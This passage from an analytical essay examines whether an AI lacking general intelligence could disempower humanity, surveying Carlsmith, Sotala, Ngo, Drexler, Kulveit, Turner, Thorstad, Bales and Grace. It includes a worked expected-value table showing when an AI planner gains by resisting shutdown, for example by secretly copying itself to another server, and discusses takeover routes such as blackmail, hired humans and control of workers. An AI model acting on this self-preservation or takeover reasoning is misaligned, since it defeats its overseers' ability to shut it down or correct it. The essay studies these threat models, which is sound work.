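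Carlsmith replied that the hope of training in such an aversion is one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system trained never to murder might settle on something close to murder that the training had missed, such as cryonically freezing people. This kind of training seems less suited to a weapon than to a household robot. A weapon's trainers have to reward it for killing some people, so they can't rely on a general aversion to violence to protect the officer.

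### A toy decision about shutdown

A planner needs to know only a few facts to have a reason to resist shutdown, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system values reaching its goal at 100 and failing at 0, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down first. If it complies, its expected value is 80. It could instead prevent the shutdown, for example by copying itself to another server. This would subtract 5 from the value of the outcome and carry some risk that the operators find out, in which case the system would never reach its goal.

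| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
| Prevent shutdown, with a 10% risk of losing everything | 0.9 × 100 − 5 | 85 |
| Prevent shutdown, with a 20% risk of losing everything | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | 75 |
| Attempt world takeover, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success | 0.001 × 100 | 0.1, before any costs |

The planner does better by resisting at a 10% risk and by complying at a 20% risk. The two options are equal at 15%. To work this out it needs only a handful of facts about cause and effect:

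- it can reach its goal only while it is running;
- its operators may switch it off, and the chance is about one in five;
- an action within its reach would prevent this;
- the action would use up resources worth 5;
- the operators may discover what it has done, and it would then lose everything.

An employee who hides a mistake from a manager reasons from similar facts. The risk of discovery is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often the operators check their records and how they would interpret a strange entry. A planner that knew more about people would estimate it better, but one that knows little will still act on whatever estimate it has. If it believes the risk is 10% when it is really 50%, it will resist, even though resisting is worth only 45. Knowing little about people therefore makes it less likely to succeed, without making it more obedient.

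Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, gives a general version of this sum in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), the Polish translation of his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). Let P be the probability that hostile action succeeds, as the AI sees it, and EU the expected utility of an outcome. A rational AI will then turn hostile if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

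For the planner that resists at a 10% risk, P is 0.9, success is worth 95 after costs, failure is worth −5 and cooperation is worth 80. The left side comes to 85, so resisting shutdown is better than cooperating. For an attempt at world takeover, the left side is at most 0.1, so the planner has no reason to try. Sotala credits this simplified model to Carl Shulman. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Shulman argued that AIs which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity are less of a danger than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. An AI that is less likely to win a conflict also has less reason to start one.

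The result could change if taking over the world were worth much more. At odds of one in a thousand, it would have to be worth more than 80,000 to beat complying, which is 800 times the value of the original goal. Ruling the world adds little if the goal is to keep one factory running, but it might add that much if the goal is to produce as many of something as possible. The result could also change if cooperation were worth less. A planner that is certain to be destroyed if it complies loses nothing by attacking, and Sotala lists imminent destruction as a factor that makes an attack more likely. Even then, the planner in the table would do far better to copy itself quietly than to attack everyone.

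The sum can also include Garfinkel's trained aversion. If the planner counted resisting its operators as a loss of more than 5, it would comply even at a 10% risk. The sum therefore doesn't show how common resistance would be. But a planner can have a reason to resist and still know far too little to disempower humanity.

### Ngo's six abilities

The planner in the table weighs every outcome correctly and sticks to its decision. Real systems may do this only in part. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks down being goal-directed into six abilities and treats each as a spectrum:

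- **Self-awareness** is understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A system trained on abstract third-person data might have a sophisticated model of physics that leaves out the system itself.
- **Planning** is considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A question-answering system might consider only plans for solving one subproblem and then the next.
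- **Consequentialism** is choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only partly, since they often follow rules about how to act.
- **Scale** is being sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. A system that cares only about small-scale events may ignore what its actions do later.
- **Coherence** is being unified behind the plan it judges best. People lack it when they are in two minds or when their goals keep changing.
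- **Flexibility** is adapting plans as circumstances change. A system might lack it if, in training, its first plan was usually good enough.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic, and may have traces of some of the others. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. Ngo doesn't think the list is complete, but it shows that there are many ways to be only partly an agent.

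None of the six criteria measures the breadth of a system's knowledge or how many jobs it can do, which helps the defender. Garfinkel's weapon could score high on planning, consequentialism and coherence with little knowledge beyond the battlefield. But scale and flexibility are harder to combine with narrow knowledge. A planner whose goals concern effects on the whole world over decades has to model a lot of the world to predict those effects. One that adapts to whatever its opponents do needs something close to a broad ability to learn.

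Ngo was writing about AGI, and he treats the six abilities as additions to intelligence. He can imagine language models that have none of these abilities but can answer questions no human can. The defender needs the opposite case, a machine that is highly goal-directed but only narrowly intelligent, and Ngo gives one reason to doubt that developers will produce it. He writes that humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment. Training in complex environments, especially competitive ones, would similarly favour agents that strategise over long periods and adapt to adversaries. If so, training that makes a machine a strong planner may also make it a general learner.

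This point is about how machines are likely to come about, and narrower training might work differently. Designers of a weapon, for example, could train it intensively against clever opponents in a simulation that contains only a battlefield. It might then become very flexible at fighting but remain unable to do office work.

### Sotala's routes to catastrophe

Sotala wrote his chapter because critics often dismiss the whole risk from AI after finding one doubtful step in one scenario, such as a machine that improves itself until it is superintelligent. He sets out alternatives to each step and calls the resulting paths disjunctive, meaning that A or B or C could happen and any one of them could be disastrous. The paths can also combine. Sotala (2016) points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power might later find a way to make itself far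 more powerful.

One of his alternatives replaces superintelligence with a few "crucial capabilities". In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), an English summary of the chapter, he argues that superintelligence worries people because it would by assumption include the abilities needed to take over the world, so an AI with only those abilities should worry them too. He concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, though he says there are no doubt others. How good an AI must be at any of them depends on the defences it meets, so there is no fixed level of skill at which an AI becomes dangerous.

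Sotala argues that mass destruction probably doesn't require superhuman ability. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, and the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tonnes of weaponised smallpox a year. Sotala thinks people in key positions have so far avoided the worst outcomes because of their values, not because they lacked superhuman skill. A machine with different values and the same access might therefore only need to match human experts in one of these fields.

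But most of this concerns catastrophe, which requires less than disempowerment. Sotala distinguishes a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for complete world domination, from a "major" one, which is enough to put at least ten million lives at risk. He discusses crucial capabilities mainly as a way to gain a major advantage, and two of the four example scenarios in his summary depend on them. In one, many escaped AIs attack even though they expect to lose, because each fears that a stronger AI will otherwise act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

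In the other example, an AI that advises Google on strategy helps the company become the dominant world power. The AI needs few abilities of its own because Google already has engineers, money and lawyers. When a narrow system achieves world dominance in Sotala's examples, it does so through an organisation that supplies what it lacks.

His alternatives also help with only part of the argument. He sorts them under headings that include where an AI's abilities come from, how it gains the freedom to act, and how capable it must be before it turns on people. More options under one heading make that step easier, but each of his scenarios still needs something from every heading. In the chapter, he also leaves aside whether an AI would have harmful values in the first place.

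Sotala also does not remove general intelligence altogether. He drops the requirement that a dangerous machine must outperform people in every domain, but his machine could still have broad knowledge or be a general learner. He calls this narrowly gifted machine a "dumb" AGI, and most of his chapter is about AI advanced enough to count as AGI, although the abstract adds that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence.

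### Where a narrow expert would fail

A critic can reply that a narrow expert would succeed in its specialty but fail wherever its weak areas mattered. A superhuman hacker might empty a bank's accounts but be unable to stop a court from freezing the money. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two thresholds of intelligence and freedom from bugs, one for escaping and attacking humanity and a "much, much higher" one for succeeding. We should therefore expect huge numbers of AIs that could attack humanity without being able to defeat it.

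In the comments on *The bullseye framework*, a post on the same forum that argues against AI doom, one commenter makes the same objection in terms of skills. The commenter says that an agent would have to be close to the best in all the areas that matter to conquer the world, and that hardly any human is. Another replies that general-purpose AIs tend to improve at everything together, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This may well be true, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that a few strong abilities are enough. If abilities rise together, the first AI that can conquer the world will be an expert in most areas, as the first commenter said it would have to be.

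Another reply is that an AI's weaknesses matter only if someone is left to exploit them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the usual argument as including the possibility that minds only mildly beyond ours could come up with highly destructive ideas. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might then need only one ability. But most goals require someone to keep the power stations running after an attack. Sotala notes that an attack on vital infrastructure may also require the ability to rebuild it, and that an AI is more likely to attack if existing automation already lets it manage without human workers. So an AI that wants to keep pursuing a goal still needs a broad range of abilities to be available for maintenance, whether they are its own or those of other machines or people.

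A defender who wants to keep the system narrow has to explain how it could make up for what it can't do.

Sotala suggests that an AI skilled at social manipulation could recruit people with the skills it lacks, and that one skilled at hacking could find material for blackmail. He also cites J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI would do better to improve whatever it is best at and buy the rest from others. This requires the broad knowledge of a client, but not broad expertise. A homeowner can hire an electrician without being able to rewire a house, but has to know that the problem is electrical and notice if the lights still don't work. However, the hired people can talk, refuse or make demands, and an AI that depends on them has not yet disempowered them.

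A planner that is bad at chemistry or accounting could use software that is good at it. It would still need enough broad, shallow knowledge to choose the right tool and to recognize when to distrust the result. Whether the system has broad expertise then depends on whether we count the software as part of it. The planner may be narrow on its own but able, with its software, to do most of what human experts do.

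A system that can run thousands of copies of itself can do far more work at once. Sotala thinks that such numbers could make coordinated operations possible on a massive scale even if the AI were not superintelligent. Copying doesn't bring general intelligence back in, but it only helps if the system was short of time or attention. It doesn't add an ability that the system lacks, such as telling when a person is lying.

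**Learning what is missing.** A system that found it was weak at law could study law. This is the most complete answer to the objection because it works for weaknesses that nobody foresaw. But it is also the largest concession, because a machine that can learn whatever its plans require has broad learning ability, which makes it an AGI by Arbital's definition, even if it starts out expert in only one thing.

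Its developers might fill the gaps instead. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* points out that AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and now answers century-old conjectures every week. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, has found that many people expect AI's abilities to even out over time, though she notes that the strongest ones could also pull further ahead of the rest. If developers fill the gaps, a system can be narrow and unable to learn for itself while its successors become steadily more general. A defender can then say that the dangerous machine might be an early version, with one superhuman skill and most of its gaps unfilled. To do more than local damage, though, that machine would have to rely on hired people or on tools, so it would need to understand every kind of work it couldn't do itself at least as well as a client does.

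## The case that planning and awareness need not sit inside one AI system

An AI, the lawyers it hires and the accounting software it relies on might together meet conditions that none of them meets alone. Such a group could disempower humanity even if every machine in it were narrow, and we would miss the danger by asking whether any one machine is generally intelligent. People might supply the planning and awareness, or many specialised machines might supply them jointly. Humanity could also lose control without anyone planning it.

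### When a human does the planning

In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It plans strategically, decides to convert all available matter, including people, into paperclips, and succeeds. That AI is an APS system. Now suppose a second AI is superb at organising production but can't plan strategically and doesn't understand what power would allow it to do. A woman who wants power takes charge of it. She writes its plans step by step, makes the decisions at critical moments, hides the project from the authorities and expands it as her power grows. Everyone else loses control of the future, as they would have under the first AI.

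People have already combined their own strategy with a capable tool on a much smaller scale. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals of its own, and the people behind it spent years on planning and intelligence work. An intelligence agency could direct an AI that was superhuman at hacking and manipulation in the same way, with its officers deciding when to attack and when to hide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, but add that severe harm is far from permanent disempowerment and that each step between them needs its own argument.

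One objection is that the woman and her AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties. The AI has the advanced capability and she has the planning and awareness, so the example merely divides the properties between them.

The division could still matter in practice. Police, laws and access controls already exist to stop people from misusing dangerous things, but nobody has solved the technical problem of keeping a machine from developing dangerous goals. The woman also has to send instructions and move money, which investigators can look for, while a machine can plan unobserved. And she can direct only so many AIs at once, a limit that autonomous systems don't have.

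These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't answer the objection. The limit on how many AIs she can direct makes her less likely to succeed, because she would probably need assistants, who might refuse to help or turn against her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse orders. To manage without assistants, she would need machines that could do their jobs, which would take a much wider range of abilities than making paperclips.

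Some people see nothing new in this scenario, because powerful tools have always been dangerous in the wrong hands. One reply is that a nuclear weapon can only destroy, while a single AI might excel at research, manipulation and economic disruption. This reply runs into the same difficulty, because an AI with all those abilities would be a new kind of tool but no longer a narrow one.

The example shows that someone could use an AI to take over the world even if the AI didn't understand power. But the woman supplies much of the general competence herself, so the example doesn't show that disempowerment is possible without it. It also differs from what Carlsmith's six premises describe, which is AI systems seeking power in ways that nobody intended.

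### When many specialised systems plan together

Carlsmith already allows many small systems to meet his capability condition together. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel extended the idea to planning by imagining a fully automated corporation in which no single AI system plans much, although it may be fair to say that the corporation does. Much human work is already organised like this. For example, thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software have developed the International Space Station. Garfinkel expected that automated science and engineering would also involve many distinct parts.

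He thought this could matter a great deal. The study of institutions might become a better guide than human psychology, and serious misalignment might come more from how people connect the models than from how they train each one. He suggested that Carlsmith concentrate on unified systems and perhaps define APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of models. He was also more optimistic about a world where power-seeking emerges from many systems interacting, though he did not consider this view robust. If no individual system sought power, some precautions, such as keeping humans in the loop, would be much more promising.

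Carlsmith shared this optimism. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often be wrong. However, he cautioned against concluding that modular AI would have none of the problems he described. If developers have to use machine learning even for basic tasks, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the modules, where it is hard to inspect. Developers might then have to understand both opaque models and a complicated institution. He thought modularity matters only if it makes a system easier to understand or control.

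If a network can count as an APS system, its understanding of power may be spread over thousands of models, and the critic has to ask whether the whole network is generally intelligent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to say it is, proposing that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Drexler says we would be inclined to call a coordinated pool of these systems general, high-level AI if it could do physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft, discuss its work in ordinary language and develop the next generation of AI. The pool would also have broad learning ability, because one of its services would be to develop new services. For example, it could build a program for chemistry even if its translation program never learned the subject.

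Drexler denies that such a pool of services has to behave as a single agent. One service may propose a plan while another looks for flaws in it, and a user can consult either. Even if every service consistently maximises something, the pool as a whole need not. He is therefore describing general intelligence without a unified agent, whereas Carlsmith's defenders are looking for a dangerous agent that isn't generally intelligent. Drexler does accept that people could combine services into an agent, and he calls the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "a real concern". But an agent formed from a comprehensive pool of services would be very general.

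Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* for a network of agents that is generally intelligent although none of its members is. In their example of a financial report, one agent delegates the work, another finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures and another analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results. They expect economic pressure to favour such networks, because a specialised agent is often cheaper than the most powerful model.

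A single human analyst could write the financial report, so the example shows only that agents can combine their skills. Tomašev and colleagues set a much higher standard for a patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve problems that none of its members can solve alone, in enough cognitive domains to count as generally intelligent. It might reach that standard gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better system for distributing tasks, and people might not recognise that it had. It could include human experts who did narrow jobs for it, as long as the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

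Strategic awareness may be harder to spread across a network than skill. One agent might know how banks freeze accounts and another how courts issue orders, but a plan to protect stolen money has to use both facts. If a coordinating agent combines them, it needs the same broad, shallow knowledge that a narrow AI would need to hire experts.

A market might combine them without a coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues compare some networks of agents to financial markets, where prices bring together information from many people. Suppose many agents rent computers and begin to expect shutdowns. They bid up the price of backup machines, so suppliers offer more of them. The network becomes harder to switch off, as it might if a planner were protecting it, but no agent has planned this. The network probably does not meet Carlsmith's awareness condition, because the price of a backup machine contains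 no model of who wants the network shut down or what they might do next.

There may also be a limit to how simple the members can be. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which good coordination can't make up for agents below a "cognitive floor". Crude agents can support a division of labour between a coder and a reviewer, but not a whole organisation. This doesn't mean every member must be generally intelligent, since a specialist can be far from crude. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes groups whose members are already AGIs. It therefore offers a route from general intelligence to superintelligence, and doesn't suggest that a group could do without general intelligence.

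Tomašev and colleagues partly support Garfinkel's optimism. They suggest that governing the transactions between agents, which overseers can record, may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one powerful system. But agents might collude, and it can be hard to say who is responsible when many of them contribute to an outcome.

If a network of specialised AI systems could disempower humanity, no individual machine would have to be generally intelligent for AI to do so. Disempowerment might still require general competence, since the network as a whole would have it. Tomašev and colleagues themselves call such a network an AGI.

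### When nobody plans it

Garfinkel thinks that enough experience could replace planning, and gives the example of a chess program that learns to protect its queen just by playing many games. A queen helps in most positions, much as money and computers help with most goals. So a system could learn to keep something useful without understanding why it is useful.

Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel were using "planning" in different senses. Garfinkel meant using an internal simulation to improve a system's general way of responding to situations. Carlsmith meant choosing an action by modelling its effects, which a system can do even if its general way of responding stays the same. He added that a system could learn to plan through trial and error, and then plan something that nobody had rewarded. He found it hard to see how a system that didn't plan in his sense could do some tasks, such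 as working out how to build a car on an unfamiliar planet, from the materials there, by a deadline.

The queen example is a poor model for a sudden takeover, because a machine would get few chances to practise one. It better fits the small gains in power that companies and governments make all the time. A company that replaces workers with machines, or lobbies against a regulation, soon finds out whether doing so is profitable, and its competitors can copy it if it is.

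Kulveit and colleagues describe how small steps of this kind could disempower humanity. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI does this work instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people, and anyone who insists on keeping humans in charge may fall behind competitors who don't.

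Each change can make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. People might remain prosperous but have almost no influence, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and other necessities. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* similarly tells stories in which no single human or machine agent causes human extinction.

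Carlsmith might not count every version of this as disempowerment. Garfinkel asked him about *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson imagines computer emulations of human minds taking over the economy. Carlsmith said he tends to think of such emulations as human. But if they weren't human and gained all the power through voluntary, mutually beneficial trades, he thought this would be an edge case for his definition, even if most humans, on reflection, would not have wanted the result. Either way, gradual disempowerment does not follow the path in his premises, because it doesn't require any AI to seek power.

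This is the strongest case against requiring strategic awareness. People and machines would still plan, but only for ordinary purposes such as cutting costs or winning a contract, and none would need to foresee the overall result.

However, this loss of influence requires AI to have a great deal of general competence. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to happen mainly because machines become more competitive in "almost all societal functions", including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Weaving machines and calculators took over narrow tasks and left people other work to move to. AI could be different because it might outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by this breadth of expert performance, though here it may be spread over many machines. This requires much more of AI than Carlsmith's criteria require of an APS system.

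A defender could reply that much less automation might be enough. Kulveit and colleagues mention states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens, even though oil has no intelligence. Perhaps a government could ignore its people once AI provided its income and police. But the rulers of oil states still need the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families, and misrule in one country falls short of disempowering nearly everyone.

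The loss also has to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a lot to machines and still be able to replace them or take back the decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while societies still needed human electricians, nurses or soldiers, these workers could go on strike and demand some control. A machine planning to keep power could try to break the strike. Without such planning, people would keep this leverage until machines could do nearly every essential job.

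## How much awareness it takes to disempower humanity

Humanity has not permanently lost its future as long as human workers can stop the machines. A system trying to disempower people would have to reach the point where they no longer can, and recognizing that power is useful is only a small part of what that takes. The term "strategic awareness" covers everything the system would need, which is one reason people disagree about how broad it has to be. These requirements are easier to judge if we divide them into four achievements.

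| Achievement | What the system must know | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that an unauthorised option would help | A few facts about its task, itself and whoever might stop it | Compare plans |
| Gaining local power, such as access to computers | One kind of machine, or a few people, in detail | At least one thing that brings power, very well |
| Holding that power against an organised response | How companies, police and governments find things out and react | Predict opponents, and keep learning as they change |
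| Keeping it permanently | How an economy supplies energy, chips and repairs | Do this work, or make others go on doing it |

Garfinkel's armed drone notices that killing its officer would keep it running, and the planner in the toy shutdown decision needs only five facts to conclude that resisting might be worthwhile. Gaining local power takes skill, but one skill may be enough. A program with a thorough knowledge of computer networks might break into a data centre without knowing anything about government. So a defender of Carlsmith's criteria has good reason to say that a system with narrow knowledge could notice the benefits of power and gain some locally. But a system must keep its power to disempower humanity permanently, and that is harder with narrow knowledge.

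The four might happen almost at once. A machine can work faster than people, never gets tired and can run as many copies as there are computers for. People may also have put it in charge of important infrastructure before it tries anything. Someone who expects AI to disempower us this century can argue that a system only has to surpass us in enough of the fields that bring power, much as humans came to control other mammals, and that the rest would follow. But we can't work out from a machine's speed or the number of its copies how many fields are enough, a question Carlsmith's "broad enough" left open.

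### Considering a plan to go rogue

Carlsmith has restated the awareness condition twice since 2021. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he requires "takeover-inclusive search", meaning that the plans the system considers must include one for taking over. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he requires the system to consider a "rogue option", a plan to gain or keep power in ways that people did not intend and would object to. Strategic awareness is now a means to considering such a plan, because the system has to know enough to recognise the paths to power and what the power would be good for.

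Knowing enough to disempower humanity doesn't guarantee that a system will consider doing it. Someone who goes out for a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would dismiss the idea at once if it occurred to them. Carlsmith also imagines a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour, even though it would be very profitable by his own standards. A machine could know as much about power as a historian does and never consider seizing any. If developers could filter the plans a system considers, they might exclude takeover without limiting what the system knows.

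The condition no longer includes the word "broad", but whether it now requires less breadth depends on the plan. Carlsmith's 2024 framework also covers milder kinds of power-seeking, such as interfering with a shutdown, which a system can consider with very little knowledge. For a takeover, the new version probably requires more than the old one. The 2021 version required a system to predict what would happen if it gained power, and the new one also requires it to see how to gain that power. The 2024 framework also assumes that the attempt has a realistic chance of success from the system's point of view, and that this point of view is reasonably accurate. A system can't estimate its chances against the whole world without a fair picture of who would oppose it.

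A system that considers the plan still has to prefer it to its other options. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she would want the money if she had to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

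According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk can skip most of this because they assume a superintelligence that could take over very easily and in many ways. It would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked killing or lying, it could choose a path that avoided them. It would only have to find controlling the world slightly more useful than not controlling it. Without that assumption, the outcome is much less clear. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with his family and also wants to be sure of having made one paperclip. If conquering the world would mean a month away from home, that person will stay home and accept some doubt about the paperclip.

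The classic argument gives less reason to expect a system to try to take over when it has fewer ways of doing so, which makes it harder to argue that the dangerous system could be narrow. A superhuman hacker with only one path to power may give it up because of a single strong aversion or a fair chance of getting caught, while a more versatile system could look for another path.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

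Thorstad questions motive more closely in his June 2026 paper. He examines two defences of the strong claim, which he doubts, that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The informal defence starts from misalignment. Thorstad points out that a system valuing green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. For the defence to work, systems must care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighs everything. Its supporters point to failures in training, such as an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider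 giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

The formal defence is a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward R, and a discount rate γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its power in a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of the best course of action from s onwards, and E averages over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. The model subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

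Turner and colleagues compare two states, where everything an agent can do from the first has a counterpart in what it can do from the second, and the second may offer more options. They consider every way of reassigning the rewards among the states, and prove that at least as many reassignments give more power to the second state as give more to the first. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so most reassignments favour staying on. In Thorstad's example, an agent can shut down for a reward of 3 or enter one of two rooms, where the best rewards are 2 and 1. The agent shuts down, but if we swap the 3 with a 1 in the right-hand room, it goes there instead.

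Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns shutdown, and avoiding shutdown requires far less than conquering anyone. He adds that if designers replaced the off state with a large, closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents go there and stay. He also argues that we can't learn what a real agent is likely to want by counting reassignments. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers could be swapped, but that doesn't show he could easily have grown up with the swapped values.

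The model also gives Carlsmith's defenders some support on how broad an agent's awareness must be. Its example world has eight states, and an agent can act optimally there by knowing only those states and which lead to which. Whatever the theorem establishes about avoiding shutdown therefore applies to agents that understand very little. This supports the claim that an agent needs little awareness to notice that power is useful. It doesn't show that so little awareness is enough to hold power, because the example world contains nobody who would try to take it back.

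### Power to do things and power over people

An AI "gaining power" may also mean different things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* people, which is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. One party can gain power to do things without anyone losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. Bales points out that instrumental convergence is about power to do things, so arguing that humans must lose power because AI will gain it switches from one meaning to the other.

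A system with a good model of machines can gain power to do things, for example by acquiring more computing resources. To exercise power over people, it also needs a good model of people. Bales gives two reasons why it might still seek power over people: human work could be useful to it, and humans who remained free might switch it off or build a rival.

Bales then separates three ways AI systems could disempower humans. They might dominate humans by exercising illegitimate power over them, leave them unable to build decent lives, or take away their influence over where civilisation goes. The last, which he calls disenfranchisement, is closest to permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense. Bales thinks it is plausible mainly if some systems have goals that cover huge scales and very long periods. A system that has to give advice on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for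 influence over civilisation's future. Even the most ambitious systems might take the rest of the galaxy but let people keep a flourishing Earth, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether that counts as disempowerment.

Holding power would be hard even for a system that understood people well. Bales expects that if it used force, people would retaliate and try to shut it down, using whatever AI they still controlled. They might also find allies among other AI systems. A system that foresaw this might prefer to trade, as countries often do when war would do them more harm than good.

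Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2022, doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the argument for AI risk assumes. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because his society has accumulated other people's discoveries and coordinates well. Within a society, intelligence seems to make much less difference. Grace puts the extra earnings of people with an IQ of 130 at very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. The Manhattan Project, she adds, still took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

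On this view, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would get a somewhat larger share of what society already offers. It might get less than a person would, since it may be unpaid, untrusted and without legal rights. Grace thinks it matters more how much thinking AI does in total and how much of that goes into seizing power. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but ones as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could.

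A narrow expert on its own would not get far, but a single general intelligence might not either, so being general doesn't guarantee the ability to hold power. Grace also grants that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. She attributes human success to these advantages, and a large enough group of machines might have them even if no member were a genius.

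Carlsmith's 2025 essay describes "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity stays in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because people actively restrict what those systems can do. These conditions can hold even if no single system could take over the world by itself. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid building a system that could easily do so, but that global vulnerability will be much harder to avoid if AI development continues.

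### Doing without human workers

A system that had beaten everyone who tried to stop it would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts for its data centres, and at present people supply all of them. Killing everyone would kill these workers too, so a system with a lasting goal would have to replace them first or control them instead.

A population of machines could do without a large part of the human economy, such as restaurants, schools and dentists. It would still need power stations, mines, chip factories, transport, construction and repair, and probably some means of defence. Doing all this requires less than OpenAI's charter requires of an AGI, but it still involves a very long list of skilled trades, many of them physical. A chip factory alone depends on many suppliers, and losing any one of them could eventually stop production. The machines would therefore need expert skill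 in many fields, but they could divide the work between them, so the one that seized power would not need all of those skills itself.

Controlling human workers would require much less of this expertise. Bales considers this possibility in his discussion of a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI systems are strong enough to gain power over people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their anger. Stronger systems would have little reason to dominate us. If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, since any system able to rule people might also be able to do without them. Even if it exists, it might be temporary, because a system that kept improving could eventually leave us alone.

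In a footnote, Bales adds a case that fits well with the defence of Carlsmith's criteria. AI systems might have the abilities needed to seize power but be weak in other respects, so that they would still benefit from human labour. Uneven abilities would then give a system a reason to dominate people, whereas earlier they seemed to be a reason it would fail.

But such a system would have to govern workers who knew more than it did about the things it depended on. When engineers reported that a turbine had failed, it would have to judge whether they were telling the truth, and it would have to keep making such judgements for as long as it ruled, while the engineers learned how to mislead it. This takes a wide understanding of people and probably an ability to keep learning. Paying the engineers might be safer, but then, as Bales points out, the argument that humans end up disempowered becomes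 more complicated.

So general intelligence seems to come back at this stage, either as expert skill spread across many machines or as the ruling system's broad and continually updated knowledge of people. A defender can still deny that one system needs both the skill and the knowledge.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted

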